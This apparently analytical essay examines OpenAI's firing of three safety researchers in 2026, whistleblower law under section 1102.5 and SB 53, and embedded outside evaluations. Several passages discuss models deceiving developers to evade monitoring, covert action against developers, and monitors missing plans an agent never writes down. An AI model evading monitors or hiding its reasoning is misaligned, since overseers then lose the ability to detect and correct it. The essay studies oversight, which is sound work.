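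OpenAI seems to have told Aschenbrenner more than it told the three in 2026. By his account, he and others pressed the company until it identified the document and then the line in it. He could then repeat these details in public, where they sounded trivial. Balesni wrote, in a post quoted by NPR, that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, "implying" that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied sharing any and called the firing "pretextual". He invited OpenAI to write to the three with specific concerns and predicted it would not. OpenAI may have said little in 2026 because it had learned from Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 that details can be used against it, but it also had the ordinary legal reasons.

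Loyalty and trust came up in both cases. Aschenbrenner told Patel OpenAI could reasonably have said it no longer trusted him to follow the company line, and parted ways with him for that reason. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI did tell them it no longer trusted them, but it also publicly accused them of breaking its rules.

Beiermeister's case is much less relevant. The accusation against her did not involve confidential information, and adult mode is a different issue from whether people can monitor advanced AI. The main similarity is that OpenAI denied any link between her firing and concerns she had raised, as it did for Aschenbrenner and for Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

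### Whether the cases form a pattern

One might infer from Wang's remark that OpenAI repeatedly finds excuses to fire people who cause trouble over safety, but there are few cases to support this. OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang in the same week after what it describes as one investigation, so their firings are better counted as one event than as three. The firings of Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister bring the total to three events in about two and a half years.

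Some critics will lose their jobs for ordinary reasons. If 100 employees were known for criticising OpenAI over safety, and the company fired 1% of its staff each year for misconduct, it would fire two or three of those critics in two and a half years even if nobody minded their criticism. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a count of fired critics means little without the firing rate for everyone else. OpenAI could work out the rates for both groups from its own records.

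Disagreement over safety has more often ended in resignation than in firing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and only about 16 were left. He described those who left as "individually giving up". Even if Aschenbrenner and Izmailov were among them, about a dozen others had left in some other way. Firing therefore seems an unusual response to dissent, although some of those who resigned may have felt pressured to leave.

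News coverage also distorts the count. Newspapers are unlikely to report that OpenAI fired someone for fraud if that person doesn't publicly dispute it. The firing of an employee who had opposed a controversial product is much more newsworthy. Landymore's headline mentioned Beiermeister's opposition to adult mode but left out the discrimination allegation. A list of firings compiled from the news will therefore overrepresent those that look like retaliation.

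But some disputed firings may never have become public. Aschenbrenner and Patel discussed reports that departing employees had to sign non-disclosure agreements to keep shares they had already earned. Anyone who signed might have stayed silent about an unfair dismissal. Aschenbrenner could speak freely because he turned down the shares, but few people would give up almost $1 million to do that.

Safety researchers are also more likely than most employees to be accused of leaking, because they often study unreleased models and discuss their work with outsiders. This could explain why such accusations came up in both 2024 and 2026, even if OpenAI had no plan to remove critics. It does not explain the case of Beiermeister, whom OpenAI accused of something other than leaking.

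The earlier firings are therefore weak evidence of a general practice, but Aschenbrenner's account is somewhat useful on its own. He says OpenAI fired him over a document he considered harmless, and would only have warned him if he had not already been warned for going to the board. If his account is accurate, something similar is more plausible in 2026, although different managers may have made the decisions. It would also be a reason to doubt OpenAI's statement, in an October 2026 internal memo quoted by NPR, that it does not "terminate employees for raising concerns", though the memo describes present practice. A written record of what OpenAI told him in 2024 would be better evidence than more cases known only from the news.

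## Whistleblower law and the legal test for pretext

Employment in California is "at will" unless a contract provides otherwise, so OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang because it no longer trusted them, because it misread a log, or for no reason at all. It could not dismiss them for a reason the law forbids. The most relevant forbidden reason here is retaliation for a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employer may not punish an employee for making. A court hearing such a claim would not decide whether the firings were fair, and it might not have to decide whether OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext.

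### The general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces, covers employees in every industry. It protects someone who reports what they have "reasonable cause to believe" is a violation of a law or regulation, even if they turn out to be wrong. The report must go to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry.

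The protection applies even when making such reports is part of the employee's job, so it covers a safety researcher who is paid to find problems. It also applies when an employer acts because it believes an employee has disclosed something or may do so. An employee who had not yet spoken to a regulator could therefore have a claim if the company fired them to prevent it. A report can be protected even if the recipient already knows about the problem, as the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 in a case about a worker who had complained to the employer. Telling OpenAI's executives that the Hugging Face incident broke the law could therefore count, although they knew about the incident.

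Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. OpenAI would probably argue that the design of an unreleased model is a trade secret. It would have more trouble arguing this about an ordinary internal remark, so whether the exception applies could depend on exactly what the researchers shared.

### What SB 53 added

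Many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers break no law, so section 1102.5 does not protect reports of them. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, partly fills this gap. According to the text on FindLaw, its whistleblower rules in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code protect reports of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk.

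The law sets a high threshold for "catastrophic". There must be a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

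The attack on Hugging Face is close to what this definition describes. An employee who reported the danger would need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's activities created a risk of $1 billion in damage, but would not have to show that this attack did that much. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by LawAI, where Charlie Bullock works, criticises the threshold as hard to calculate and likely to discourage people from speaking. It points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, while New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

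SB 53 gives this protection only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Under the definitions on FindLaw, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Korbak monitored agents for misalignment and Balesni worked on evaluations of it, so both would have a good argument for being covered. Wang's work on safety cases also involved assessing risk, but OpenAI might say that a program manager organised the work and was not responsible for the assessment. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees who work on AI safety, but expects that a court may have to decide.

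| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's whistleblower section |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Employees responsible for risks of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | A violation of any law or regulation | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53's rules for AI developers |
| Whom they may tell outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The state attorney general or a federal authority |
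| Whom they may tell inside it | Someone with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate | The same, but the colleague must also be a covered employee |
| Trade secret exception | Yes | None in the section |

### Bullock's reading and Casar's

Neither law mentions outside evaluators or journalists. In a statement that Nolan quoted on 5 October, Bullock wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or law enforcement, or who report inside their company, but not those who "disclose information to private third parties or the press". He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan also thought the three would be unlikely to qualify for protection, based on what was then public.

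Bullock seems to be right about who may receive a protected report. His statement did not explain why the law should stay that way, but one reason is that if it protected disclosures to any private safety group, a company could not stop an employee from giving its secrets to whichever group the employee trusted. But METR may understand a technical warning better than a government office, and LawAI says state agencies still need to build that expertise. SB 53 also does not protect evaluators from retaliation. If METR reported a danger to the attorney general and OpenAI then ended METR's access, METR would have no claim under the whistleblower section.

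However, Bullock was discussing disclosures to outsiders. If any of the three also reported a danger to a manager, that report could be legally protected even though their conversations with METR were not.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote that "this looks like they're firing whistleblowers", using the word in its everyday sense of someone who reveals a danger that a company would rather keep quiet. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) carried his reaction on 1 October, before the researchers had given their side. A whistleblower in that sense may have no legal protection, so Casar and Bullock do not directly contradict each other.

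The word "whistleblower" also fits awkwardly with the researchers' own defence. A whistleblower usually admits to disclosing something and argues that it was justified, but the three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

In a follow-up letter to Altman dated 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They sent 11 sets of questions in all and requested answers by 13 November.

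It is unclear whether OpenAI replied. A company does not have to answer a letter from individual members of Congress, whereas a committee can issue a subpoena. Casar had already been dissatisfied with OpenAI's response to a letter he sent in August about security lapses. He wrote that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of an investigation, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

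The October letter also raised a matter closer to what the statutes protect. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Whoever those employees were, they raised their concern inside the company, as both laws allow. Their legal protection would depend on whether they had reasonable cause to think the poor monitoring was illegal or created a catastrophic danger.

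### How an employee proves retaliation

*Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), a California Supreme Court opinion, is the leading case on proof. Wallen Lawson, who worked for the paint manufacturer PPG, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the shop stocking it would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him, and some months later the supervisor recommended firing him. PPG said it fired him for poor performance, and he had often missed his sales targets.

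A federal trial court ruled for PPG before the case reached a jury. It used a test from *McDonnell Douglas*, a 1973 US Supreme Court decision. Under that test, the employee presents a basic case of retaliation and the employer then offers a legitimate reason for the firing. To win, the employee has to prove that this reason is a pretext. The court found that Lawson had not produced enough evidence of pretext.

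The California Supreme Court decided that *McDonnell Douglas* was the wrong test for claims under section 1102.5. That test is based on the assumption that an employer has one true reason, lawful or unlawful, but managers often have several. California's legislature had put a different test in section 1102.6 in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. SB 53 uses almost identical wording for its own claims.

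Under section 1102.6, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that retaliation for a protected disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the firing. Retaliation need not have been the main reason, but the employer must have had some retaliatory intent. It is not enough that the firing came after the disclosure. An employee who shows this does not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was false.

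The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. Judges usually tell California juries that this higher standard means "highly probable". Judges apply the same rules when deciding whether a case goes to trial. Otherwise, as Kruger noted, employees might have to show that retaliation was effectively the only reason to get a trial on whether it was one of several.

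Suppose an OpenAI researcher sent out a document without permission, and the manager who fired her was also angry that she had reported a danger to the board. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, she could lose because the company really did object to the document. Under section 1102.6, her case would continue, and OpenAI would have to prove it "highly probable" that it would have fired her over the document even if she had never gone to the board. Courts don't attach a number to that standard, but a little better than even is not enough, so OpenAI would probably lose if the evidence made it only 60% likely.

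This test suits the possibility that OpenAI punished a real but minor breach more harshly because of someone's safety work. It helps an employee less if their safety work never included a protected report, because the burden then never shifts to the employer.

### Firings within 90 days

Timing might help the employee with the first step. A 2023 California law created a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected activity, though the employer can rebut it with evidence. It is less clear whether the presumption covers whistleblower claims. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), an early analysis of the bill, tied it to section 98.6 of the Labor Code and to the Equal Pay Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Amendments to California's Retaliation Law Lighten the Burden for Employees* describes it more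 broadly, as covering all the Labor Code provisions specified in the bill.

Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* records that the 2023 law also amended section 1102.5, but that section contains no 90-day presumption. The researchers could argue that the presumption applies indirectly, because section 98.6 also forbids retaliation for conduct protected by the chapter containing section 1102.5. If a court agreed, the 90-day period would begin around the start of July and include the whole Hugging Face incident. But the presumption would still require a protected disclosure within that period, and a critical post on X would not be one.

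### Korbak and contact with METR

Korbak told OpenAI that talking to METR was his job. Section 1102.5 protects disclosures that are part of someone's job, but only if they go to a permitted recipient, and METR is not a government agency and had no authority over Korbak. His lawyers might argue that METR was acting for OpenAI when it investigated the incident, so telling METR was like telling a colleague with authority to investigate. But the statute refers to "another employee", and METR's investigators were not OpenAI employees.

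Korbak would have a stronger case if he had also reported a problem internally. If he told a manager that the difficulty of monitoring the Astra models created a specific danger of agents carrying out large cyberattacks unnoticed, SB 53 might protect that report. A remark that monitoring was getting worse might be too general. He would also need evidence that the people who fired him knew about the report and that it influenced them.

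For a claim under section 1102.5, he could say that he had reported a violation of the law. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Bonta brought the case under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, and it is not a retaliation claim. It might still help an employee show that they reasonably believed OpenAI had broken the law, although that belief is judged by what the employee knew when making the report.

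If Korbak got past the first step, his job as METR's contact would help his case much more. OpenAI would have to identify a legitimate objection to how he communicated and prove that it would have fired him for that alone. It might show that it had dismissed others for using an unapproved messaging app, or that he had knowingly given METR something he was told to withhold. Evidence that other researchers had used the same app with METR and kept their jobs would make OpenAI's claim harder to prove.

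### Balesni and concerns raised with the board

According to the researchers' letter, Balesni discussed his work with executives and board members. They plausibly had authority over him, so the question of who received the report is less of a problem for him than for Korbak. His difficulty is with what he told them, because a proposal that AI companies jointly agree to keep their models' reasoning readable is not necessarily a report that OpenAI is creating a catastrophic danger. He would have a better claim if he had told the board that a particular OpenAI design would hide a serious danger, and why. His posts about the dangers of AI would not count, because he addressed them to the general public.

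Balesni's account of why OpenAI fired him might not help him. If Bullock is right, an employer may lawfully fire someone for talking too much to outside safety organisations. But under *Lawson*, Balesni would not have to prove that this reason was a pretext. He could accept that OpenAI disliked his outside contacts and argue that it also punished him for something he had told the board.

If OpenAI then cited Balesni's sharing of the materials as its reason for dismissing him, it would have to show that it would have done so even if he had said nothing to the board. Written approval from a manager would damage its case. If the materials contained trade secrets, OpenAI could also use the exception in section 1102.5, though Balesni could try to avoid it by relying on SB 53.

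The rumour about a board-level memo could also matter. Section 1102.5 covers people whose employer believes they have made a disclosure, and Justia's copy of the standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection*, includes an option for such cases. If OpenAI fired someone because it wrongly thought they had reported a violation to the board, its mistake would not necessarily be a defence. If it thought someone had leaked a board document to outsiders, the section would not protect that person.

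### Wang and the executive's email

Wang's account of the mailbox doesn't describe a protected disclosure. Opening an email is not a report. She told the executive about her own mistake, and her requests to IT concerned an access problem that was probably not illegal. To bring a whistleblower claim, she would need something else, such as a warning to a manager during her work on safety cases.

Wang might also have a claim if the email itself revealed a violation and OpenAI fired her because it feared she would report it. The law covers retaliation in anticipation of a report. But Wang has not said what was in the email or alleged that OpenAI had this motive.

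She would first have to identify a protected report and show that it contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired any employee who handled the email as she did. That could be difficult if, as she says, she opened one message by accident and reported it within minutes. It would be much easier if logs showed that she had searched the mailbox repeatedly.

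### Possible claims and other protections

As of early December 2026, none of the three is publicly known to have filed a claim. This is weak evidence that they won't, since they have a year to complain to the state Labor Commissioner and could be negotiating in private.

SB 53 would let Korbak, Balesni and Wang ask a court for a temporary order during a case, and the judge would have to consider whether the firings had frightened other employees into silence. To grant the order, the judge need only find reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. But the order could not stop OpenAI from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct, so both sides would probably argue over what was related. Employees who win can recover damages and legal fees under section 1102.5. The civil penalty is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a company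 with more than $500 million in revenue.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, might eventually give employees more protection under federal law. As introduced, it would protect reports to regulators, supervisors and members of Congress such as Casar. In October 2026, Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, so either Congress had not passed the bill or he did not think it covered them.

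OpenAI has had a published policy on raising concerns since 2024, and SB 53 now requires it to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers internally. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel. LawAI points out that protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, so an employee could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them. Korbak, Balesni and Wang have not publicly said whether they used the channel.

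## What became of the researchers' three requests

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues made three requests that OpenAI could meet whoever was right about the dismissals. They asked the company to embed outside auditors, as it had promised in September, to keep its most advanced models monitorable, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts. In an internal memo, one of OpenAI's research leaders reportedly agreed with these recommendations. The two sides are therefore arguing about what the three employees did, not about these aims. But agreeing with an aim is easy, and what OpenAI has done since is more informative.

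### The promise of employee-like access

Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. The phrase is vague, since few employees of a large company can see everything. Apollo Research interpreted it broadly. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that AI companies had committed to such access to their "training, evaluation, and deployment". Apollo also warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources. It published this on 30 September, the day before the firings became public, so the broad reading predates the criticism of OpenAI over them.

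OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with assessors. It announced four of them on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

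| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it can talk to freely |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
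| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, the programme Wang had co-led. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for further access, but Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

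OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies to which the researchers addressed their letter, will get the full version and can hear disputes about access. This is a safeguard only if the committee acts on what it reads. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

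Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about the whole programme. She said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees learn a lot from such messages without having to know in advance what to ask. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time".

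There are decent reasons to keep outsiders off Slack. Apollo also tests models from OpenAI's competitors, and a company's internal messages contain legal advice and personal matters as well as research. But these reasons were just as good on 12 September, when Altman used the word "employee-like". He could have promised access to selected models and approved people for a few weeks or months if that was what he meant.

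Apollo has since complained that OpenAI is interpreting even the narrower arrangement restrictively. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out a plan for six people to work inside the company for four months and look at training, testing and internal use. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

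OpenAI may have tightened the terms after signing, or OpenAI and Apollo may have understood them differently from the start. OpenAI had publicly promised "selected" models and checkpoints for the first of two stages, wording that the two could easily interpret differently. EconoTimes also reported that Apollo had earlier said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, so at least part of the complaint predates December. Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

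### Whether the firings made the access narrower

The researchers' letter said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". The auditors did get less than Altman had promised, but that does not show that the firings were the reason or that OpenAI used them as an excuse.

OpenAI's principles of 22 September, published before the firings, already allowed redactions and partial views of some systems. Lawyers and security staff also tend to narrow a chief executive's promise when they write it into a contract. But the rule about approved employees restricts the same kind of informal contact that OpenAI reportedly objected to in the autumn, and the people drafting it were very likely thinking about Korbak and Balesni.

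If OpenAI sent Apollo or Transluce a proposal in September, comparing its clause on talking to employees with the one they signed in November could settle whether the firings affected the terms. A sharp change after 1 October would support the researchers' fear. If the September proposal already had the same clause, the firings probably had little to do with it.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the November programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary safety pledge it had signed in the week of the firings, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from that promise, though he was glad the programme existed and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. His judgement seems fair. OpenAI has carried out part of the first request, but most of what it has left out would let an outsider notice something nobody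 had planned to show them.

### METR after the firings

METR published a study of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October, but according to EconoTimes it had finished the testing by 11 August. The study therefore does not show that METR's access continued after the firings.

OpenAI's November announcement is better evidence. Mowshowitz quotes the company as writing that it intended to conduct two assessments with METR. In one, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), particularly failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, whereas its agreement for the Hugging Face investigation had limited it to seven questions.

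The other assessment would again test how well OpenAI monitors its models. OpenAI said that it and METR had "preliminarily agreed" on this assessment, and linked to a proposal that METR had posted on 14 October, about two weeks after OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact. The two organisations were therefore still discussing work together after the dismissal, but both assessments were only plans in November. EconoTimes wrote in December that METR's evaluators had worked inside OpenAI, but that was already true in August, so the report does not show that the new work had begun.

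OpenAI partnered with the organisation that Korbak had dealt with and the one that Balesni had helped to found. If it believed that either had tried to get secrets out of its staff, it would have had good reason to choose someone else. This makes it a little more likely that, in firing the researchers, OpenAI objected to its employees' conduct and not to the outsiders'. But dropping METR in the middle of this dispute would have looked terrible, so OpenAI might have kept it on despite misgivings.

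### Keeping models monitorable

The second request is that companies reject anything that makes models harder to monitor, as long as safety depends on monitoring. It is the hardest to meet because OpenAI could have to give up a better or cheaper model. Korbak and colleagues address the request to companies, while OpenAI referred in its reply to a commitment from the whole industry, including itself.

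These positions are compatible until a competitor refuses to join. Suppose OpenAI finds a design that makes a model much cheaper to run but hides part of its reasoning, and another company is already using something similar. Under the letter's rule, OpenAI should still reject the design. A company that thinks only a joint commitment can work might decide that acting alone would achieve nothing. The researchers also wanted joint limits, and Balesni had been working on them, but they did not make OpenAI's restraint conditional on other companies' restraint.

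Some of the November programme bears on this request. Apollo plans to test, among other claims, whether people could detect a model's reasoning if it reasoned about subverting its developers. Transluce's access to raw chains of thought could also help show whether they are still informative. Such outside findings would make it harder for OpenAI to let monitorability decline quietly. But they would not oblige OpenAI to give up a design, and under Transluce's terms the public would not see results for a model OpenAI had kept internal.

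A company can also improve its monitoring without making its models more monitorable. METR's tests are meant to help a company fix gaps in the system that reads its agents' reasoning, but even a system with no gaps could miss a plan that an agent never wrote down.

In the second half of November, OpenAI also released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so strange or garbled text usually scores higher than ordinary English. If the figures are for chains of thought, a steady rise from one model to the next could mean that the reasoning was becoming less readable. A low score would be only partly reassuring, because a model can write fluent English that leaves out what it is really doing. The 2025 paper that the three researchers worked on had called for companies to publish measurements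 of monitorability, and regular perplexity figures would be a step towards that.

### Rules for talking to outsiders

As part of the third request, the researchers asked OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". The November programme partly does this for the four assessors. According to NPR, Apollo's terms allow its team to talk to employees on a list made by OpenAI. If anyone else at the company contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

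For employees on the list, this is an improvement on the summer. They know they may talk to Apollo, and a manager could hardly say later that the contact itself was improper, though they could still get into trouble over what they told Apollo or which app they used. Employees who are not on the list now have a clear rule too, but a discouraging one, because they cannot have a serious conversation with Apollo without OpenAI hearing of it. People with an awkward concern may be the least willing to accept that.

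Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo thread that Mowshowitz quotes. If an engineer mentioned that her team had skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo would have to find a record of this or ask OpenAI for a statement before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

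In August, METR published a researcher's remark about how OpenAI had trained its agents. METR could include the remark unless OpenAI removed it, whereas Apollo's terms require someone to confirm such a remark before it can be included. The new rule protects readers from rumors and may protect the employee, but it also gives OpenAI more control over what the public learns from its staff.

None of this would have given Balesni much guidance, because he was discussing possible commitments with people at other companies, not helping an assessor with an agreed study. A rule for work like his would have to cover who may receive a draft, who checks it first, and whether removing the sensitive details is enough.

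### Evidence of a chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues wrote that they were worried communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They may well have heard this from friends at OpenAI, but they had already left the company and described no particular case. Forlini reported on 9 October that there was a debate inside OpenAI about the firings. So at least some employees were still willing to argue about them, though people often tell a trusted colleague things they would not tell a manager or METR.

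A chilling effect is hard to observe because it consists of things people don't say. The best evidence would come from comparing the same behaviour before and after 1 October. In August several researchers told METR things that went beyond its seven questions. If METR speaks to a similar group this winter and everyone answers only what is asked, that would suggest researchers have become more careful. Staff could also report in an anonymous survey whether they had held back a concern and why. OpenAI has records of how many people use its internal channel for reporting dangers, and how many ask permission to speak to outsiders.

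Raw counts could mislead, because people report more when more goes wrong. In an invented example, 20 employees raise concerns in September and 30 do in November. They might still be more afraid than before, since there may have been twice as much to worry about. Anthropic's staff would be a useful comparison because they work on similar systems and face similar public alarm. A drop in open criticism at OpenAI alone would be more suspicious than a drop at both companies. Even with a careful comparison, it would be hard to separate the effect of the firings from that of the reported searches of personal phones, which could frighten people by themselves.

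Leaks to the press would not settle whether ordinary safety staff still felt free to speak, either. The Wall Street Journal's report of 22 October, which EconoTimes recounts, contained details of OpenAI's investigation, so someone who knew about it had probably talked to a reporter. That person could have been a manager defending the decision or somebody close to the three researchers.

The letter was also mainly about raising problems inside the company and working closely with outside experts, not about talking to the press. An employee who no longer trusts those routes may turn to a journalist, so a chilling effect could increase leaks. Leaks could also increase because the models had become more frightening. Statements that employees made under their own names, or to METR with a manager's knowledge, would be much better evidence than leaks that they still felt free to speak.
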